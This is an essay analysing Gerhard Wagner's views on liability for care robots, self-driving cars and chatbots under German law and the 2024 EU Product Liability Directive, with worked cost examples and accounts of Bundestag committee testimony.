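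His lecture on care robots helps explain the second position. A robot might lift a nursing home resident too abruptly and break her hip, even though the home tested and maintained the robot and trained its staff. If a court examines only the home's own conduct, the home may escape liability by showing that it could neither foresee nor control what the robot did. If a nurse had carelessly made the same movement, the home would have to pay, because under German contract law a party answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform its obligations, however carefully it chose them. The home would therefore escape this liability by replacing the nurse with a robot.

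This can distort the choice between nurses and robots. Suppose nurses cost the home €10,000 a month for a task and cause €300 of expected harm, while robots cost €9,900 and cause €600. Nurses are cheaper overall, at €10,300 against €10,500. A home that pays only for the harm done by nurses will compare €10,300 with €9,900 and choose the robots.

Wagner discusses extending vicarious liability (liability for wrongs committed by somebody else) to machines. Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, argued in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?", 2018) that a firm that delegates decisions to software should be liable for the software's errors as it would be for an employee's. The expert group made a similar recommendation, using a hospital with a surgical robot as an example.

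Under this "digital vicarious liability", the court measures the robot's conduct against the standard of care for the task. The nursing home pays if the robot fell short of that standard, even if the home itself was not at fault, and pays nothing if the robot performed as well as anyone could expect. Wagner can therefore consistently regard fault as the right standard for ordinary risks while objecting to applying it only to the operator's own conduct.

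The solution works best where the victim has a contract with the operator, as the resident does. A passer-by would have to rely on German tort law, under which an employer can escape liability for an employee's wrongful act by proving that it selected and supervised the employee carefully. If courts applied this rule to robots, they would again be examining the operator's own care, though with the burden of proof reversed. Teubner would not allow operators this defence. Wagner says only that the analogy to employees is conceivable, and he rejects an analogy to the liability of animal keepers.

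The analogy also fits private owners badly. A homeowner who hires a gardening firm is not normally liable for the firm's mistakes, so the analogy gives no reason to hold the homeowner liable for a robot mower's mistakes.

Finally, courts would need to decide what counts as a mistake by a machine, which is close to deciding whether the product is defective. If the machine did make a mistake, the producer will usually be liable as well. The resident then gains a second defendant, the home, which she already knows and has a contract with, but the producer's incentives barely change unless the home seeks recourse against it. In the example, a producer that had to pay the €600 would add it to the price of the robots, so the home would choose nurses even without vicarious liability. Vicarious liability therefore matters most when the producer does not pay for the harm, for example because the resident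 cannot prove a defect.

### Making the robot itself liable

The European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that a robot might become a legal person, or "ePerson", and owe damages itself. Unlike some critics, Wagner accepts that the law can make non-humans legal persons for practical purposes, as it does with companies. He objects that a robot has no assets, so victims would get nothing unless someone provided a fund or insurance. Of the two, he prefers compulsory insurance, which does not tie up capital. Even then, the producer and the user would be shielded from any damages above the insured amount, and so would have less reason to prevent severe accidents. The threat of damages would not influence the robot either, since what it learns depends on its code and not on money. Wagner concedes that an ePerson would have one benefit with unbundled products, because a victim could claim from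 the robot's insurer without knowing which component had failed. The insurer would bear the risk of seeking recourse from the hardware producer, the programmer or the user. But a legislature could achieve this without creating a legal person, by making whoever assembles or alters a robot strictly liable and requiring that person to insure, much as German law already does with car keepers.

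## How strict producer liability should be

Wagner would make the producer of a closed product pay for accidents caused by a defect. For a driving program, how strict this rule is depends largely on how courts define a defect. The producer could have to pay for almost every crash under one definition, and for fewer crashes than careless human drivers would under another.

### Why a design defect resembles negligence

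When a claimant alleges a design defect, the court compares the product with a safer version the producer could have built, considering what that version would have cost and how many accidents it would have prevented. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in a 2009 case brought by a driver whose airbags had inflated without a crash.

Wagner finds the label "strict" misleading for design-defect liability because courts test for a defect as they test for negligence, by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an update to a driving program would prevent five crashes that do €40,000 of harm each. If the update costs €100,000, the program is defective without it. If it costs €300,000, the court finds no defect, and the producer owes the five victims nothing. Under either kind of liability, the producer can ignore harm that is too expensive to prevent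 when it decides how many cars to sell.

### Three tests for a driving program

The calculation is harder for a program that makes millions of decisions and has no obvious safer version to compare it with. Wagner considers three benchmarks. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 crashes, one producer's fleet causes 20, and the best program on the market, a rival's, causes 15. A careful human would have avoided 12 of the fleet's 20 crashes.

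| Benchmark | Finding | Crashes the producer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human driver | Defective in the crashes that such a driver would have avoided | 12 |
| The best program on the market | Defective, because the rival's program causes only 15 crashes | 20 |
| The whole fleet's record, measured against human drivers | Not defective | 0 |

Courts know the human benchmark well from a century of road accidents, but Wagner rejects it because programs and people make different mistakes. A program never drives drunk, but it may fail to recognise an overturned lorry that any driver would see. If courts apply the benchmark to each crash separately, the producer pays for its program's unusual errors, while the crashes that the program prevents do not count in the producer's favour.

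The lack of credit is not a decisive objection, since a surgeon who has saved 80 patients is still liable for one careless operation. The effect on programming is a more serious objection. Suppose an update makes the program check every object for longer. This removes six of the 12 odd errors but slows the car's reactions, which adds ten crashes that no human could have avoided. The producer is then liable for six crashes instead of 12, even though the total number of crashes rises from 20 to 24.

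If courts used the best program as the benchmark, every other program would be defective and, Wagner objects, only the market leader could escape liability. In the example, the producer's fleet causes 20 crashes and its rival's causes 15. At €40,000 a crash, the producer would owe €800,000. Cutting its crashes to 16 would still leave it owing €640,000, but at 14 it would owe nothing and the rival would owe €600,000. Liability would depend on a producer's rank, and newcomers would pay most because their programs have had the least time on the road. The 2024 directive rules out this benchmark by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. A rival's record can still be evidence that a safer design was feasible.

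Wagner's own test is whether all the cars that run the same program, taken together, cause unreasonably many accidents. This suits software because a producer changes the program for the whole fleet, not for one crash. He admits that it is hard to say how many accidents are too many.

If human drivers would cause 100 crashes, a fleet that causes 20 easily passes a comparison with them, and liability gives its producer no reason to reduce the 20. A better benchmark would be the number of crashes that would remain if the producer had made every safety improvement worth its cost. With the €100,000 update, that number is 15. Using this benchmark means returning to the usual cost-benefit test for design defects, but only the producer knows which updates it considered and what they would have cost.

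Chance also makes it hard to judge a fleet by its crash record. If crashes happen independently, a fleet that should average 15 crashes will have 20 or more about one time in eight. Over ten times the distance, a fleet that should average 150 will almost never have 200. Courts could therefore judge large fleets fairly reliably, but not new ones, whose safety is the most uncertain.

A court that found the fleet defective would still have to decide who can claim. The missing update caused five of the 20 crashes, and perhaps nobody can tell which five. Paying each victim a quarter of the loss, or €10,000, would make the producer pay €200,000 in total, which equals the harm it should have prevented. But German courts generally award either full compensation or none.

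The fleet test also works badly with Wagner's plan for self-driving cars, under which the keeper's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from the producer. If the fleet passes the test, the insurer pays for all 20 crashes and cannot recover anything from the producer, even for the 12 that a careful driver would have avoided.

### From waiting to liability without a defect

In 2019 Wagner proposed that legislators proceed in steps. They should first wait for evidence of how well product liability works for autonomous systems. If victims cannot prove defects, legislators should reverse the burden of proof, so that the producer must show that its program was not defective. If that is not enough, they should drop the defect requirement, which would make the producer strictly liable in the full sense.

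Suppose that defects caused eight of the 20 crashes and that the victims can prove this in three. In nine of the other 12, the producer could prove that there was no defect. Under the existing rule, the producer pays for three crashes. If the burden of proof is reversed, it pays for 11, because it must also cover the other five crashes that defects caused and the three in which it cannot prove that there was no defect. If liability does not require a defect, it pays for all 20.

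Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the evidence will arrive. Victims who expect to lose do not sue, and claims that insurers settle at flat rates produce no court judgments. A shortage of cases could therefore mean either that defects are rare or that nobody can prove them.

Dropping the defect requirement would remove the benchmark problem. The producer would compare the €40,000 it pays for each crash with the cost of preventing the crash, and no court would have to check the comparison. But courts would still have to decide which accidents to attribute to the machine, because it makes little sense to make the producer pay when a drunk cyclist rides into a stationary robotaxi.

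Guerra, Parisi and their co-authors address that case with "manufacturer residual liability", which combines negligence for operators and victims with strict liability for the producer. If human carelessness caused five of the 20 crashes, the producer pays for the other 15. Courts would examine what people did, which they are used to judging, and would not have to examine the software. A producer whose cars had only five crashes not caused by human carelessness would save €400,000 over the same distance and could charge less. Guerra and colleagues expect such savings to drive unsafe robots off the market.

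Their rule has a weakness that Wagner's does not. Suppose an owner carelessly ignores a warning to clean a sensor, and the producer could have prevented the crash with a cheap program that stops the car when the sensor is dirty. If a negligent owner must bear the whole loss, the producer has no reason to write that program. Under a defect rule, a court could hold the producer liable as well, because some owners will predictably ignore warnings.

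In his later work, Wagner gives little sign of wanting legislators to make producers liable without a defect. His 2020 article is about moving responsibility from users to producers, which is a separate question from how strict the producer's liability should be. In 2022 he praised the Commission's draft of a new Product Liability Directive, which extended liability to software but kept the defect requirement. He was doubtful about the Commission's accompanying proposal for an AI liability directive, which would have left fault-based liability to national law while helping claimants prove their case.

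### Burden of proof in the new law

Wagner advised waiting in 2019, but the EU's 2024 directive already shifts part of the burden of proof to producers. In October 2026 the Bundestag passed the act that adopts the directive in Germany, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The act applies from 9 December, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on the technology site ifun.de. Products put on the market before then stay under the old law.

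Under the bill that the Bundestag's legal affairs committee examined in April, courts presume a defect if the producer withheld evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, courts also presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The producer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

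The presumption for obvious malfunctions fits poorly with Wagner's fleet test. A car that drives into a parked fire engine seems to have malfunctioned, however good the fleet's record is. Courts will have to decide whether producers can rebut the presumption with fleet statistics. If they cannot, the law will in practice come close to the human benchmark that Wagner rejects.

Wagner found a contradiction in the directive's rules on safety violations. One provision treats a violation as a defect, while another only presumes a defect, which the producer could then disprove. He advised the Bundestag to copy the contradiction into German law and leave it to the EU's Court of Justice to resolve, because a German solution might breach the directive.

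The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), a verbatim record of the committee's hearing on 13 April, contains witnesses' conflicting views on how these rules would work. Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who represents only companies in product liability cases, welcomed easier proof for claims about AI because consumers cannot see how it works. But he feared "liability for complexity" if judges accepted a low probability to avoid a difficult inquiry. Producers would then pay for suspected defects, he said, and premiums and prices would rise. Christiane Wendehorst thought the presumption of causation was sensible and close to what German courts already do.

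Bellinghausen's concern is reasonable, but the result he fears is close to the reversed burden of proof that Wagner was willing to consider in 2019. In the example, the producer would pay €120,000 too much, because it would be liable for the three crashes that nobody can explain. Under the existing rule, it pays €200,000 too little, because victims cannot prove five of the defects.

### Access to the producer's evidence

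Of all the parts of the reform, Wagner most welcomed the right to evidence, which lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. He wants this right in all civil suits. German law already grants it to patent holders, victims of cartels and some investors, but not to people injured in road accidents or by defective medicines. The reform's version apparently will not even apply when somebody sues a producer for negligence over the same product. Wagner calls it absurd to rank those interests above compensation for severe injuries.

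Julian Kulaga, who spoke for the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, warned that a competitor could secretly finance a group action to obtain source code or manufacturing methods. The bill let courts punish misuse with a fine of up to €100,000 or a year's detention, which he thought was too little to deter the theft of a valuable secret. He asked for an in camera procedure, in which an expert sees the secret material and reports on it without revealing it to the claimant.

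Wagner also called for such a procedure, although it restricts the claimant's right to be heard. He told the committee, however, that most claimants want to know about customer complaints and recorded accidents, which are not trade secrets. His point holds for his fleet test, which depends on crash counts and distances driven. But a claimant trying to show that the producer should have installed a safer program may need the development files that Kulaga wants to protect.

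Felix Methmann, for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, wanted claimants to have a right to information before they sue, so that they could judge their chances. Wagner saw little need for it, because if the producer refuses to provide information, the claimant can sue for damages at once and request disclosure during the lawsuit. That is a good option for an insurer, but an individual victim might not risk the cost of a lawsuit just to find out whether the claim has any merit.

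None of this helps a claimant if no defendant can pay. Producers outside the EU have to name a representative within it, who is liable under the new rules. Gabriele Bernhardt of the consumer advice centre in Baden-Württemberg reported cases in which the representative had no money and the consumer also had to pay the legal costs. Wagner proposed compulsory insurance for representatives, partly because insurers would check whom they were covering.

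### The development-risk defence

A producer can also escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science and technology at the time. Under the 2024 directive, the relevant time includes the period in which the producer still controls the product, for example through updates. EU states may abolish the defence, but those that already had it may do so only for particular kinds of product and for reasons of public interest.

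Wagner supported the German government's decision to keep the development risk defence. He knows of no case in 40 years in which a producer used it successfully in Germany. German courts do not allow it for manufacturing defects, and a design is defective only if a safer one was available at the time, so the defence covers hardly anything. He added that German law already excludes it for genetically modified products and that he sees no reason to single out other industries.

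The court record is weaker evidence than it appears. If the defence has never succeeded, abolishing it would have cost producers little. The defence may also have discouraged claims or reduced settlements in disputes that never reached judgment. Experience with cars and kitchen appliances is also a poor guide to programs that learn after they are sold and may develop faults that no test could have revealed.

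Wagner's example of genetic engineering also counts against him. He explains that the law there is stricter because the risks are especially hard to foresee, and he has used the same reasoning to reject immunity for new technology. If the dangers of some autonomous systems are just as hard to foresee, those systems are candidates for the same exception. Abolishing the defence would still not make liability purely strict, because the victim would have to show that the product was defective by the standards of its time.

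On the consumer side, Methmann accepted the defence but wanted a fund for victims in cases of hardship. All producers would pay into it because they all benefit from the defence, and online marketplaces would contribute too. Bellinghausen objected that companies would be paying for accidents they had nothing to do with. By Wagner's reasoning, another drawback is that a flat contribution gives no individual producer a reason to search for unknown dangers. The fund would still spread a loss that otherwise falls on one person.

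### Design, content and false information from chatbots

The bill treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it. In her written evidence, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wendehorst (2026) asked for the law to confirm that it covers everything the German Civil Code calls a "digital product", including online games and social media. Otherwise it would remain uncertain whether somebody could claim for addiction or depression caused by a platform's design.

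Wendehorst and Wagner also disagreed about how far Germany may go beyond the directive, which does not protect property used only for business. If a defective product causes a pile-up, the directive allows the owner of a private car to claim, but not the owner of a delivery van. Wagner calls this absurd. Wendehorst argued that Germany was free to extend liability to business property. Wagner doubted this because the Court of Justice had struck down a similar French rule. He preferred to leave such cases to negligence law.

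Wagner excludes information from strict producer liability. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. Wagner applies this ruling to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The preamble to the 2024 directive states that information is not a product, so a developer is not liable under the directive for grossly false medical advice, even if the user falls ill.

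Wagner considers this exclusion right and important. He argues that the concept of a defect is unsuitable for weighing freedom of information against the protection of personality, including reputation. This is convincing for defamation, but the directive does not compensate for injured reputations anyway. The exclusion matters mainly where false information leads to bodily injury or property damage, and his argument is weaker there. A developer that can correct dangerous advice for millions of users with one update has the same kind of control as the producer of a self-driving car. The boundary is also hard to defend. If a language model sets the wrong dose on an infusion pump, the patient can probably claim for defective software, but may have no such claim if the model tells a nurse the same dose and she sets the pump.

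Fault-based liability remains, and the proposed AI liability directive would have made it easier to use by giving claimants access to evidence and, in some circumstances, a presumption of causation. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Wagner told the Bundestag that this was right. His position is consistent, because he wants everyone who brings a civil claim to have access to evidence, not just people harmed by AI. But until the Bundestag creates that general right, which it has not yet done, a patient injured by a chatbot's false advice has to prove the developer's negligence without the help that the new act gives to somebody injured by a robot mower.
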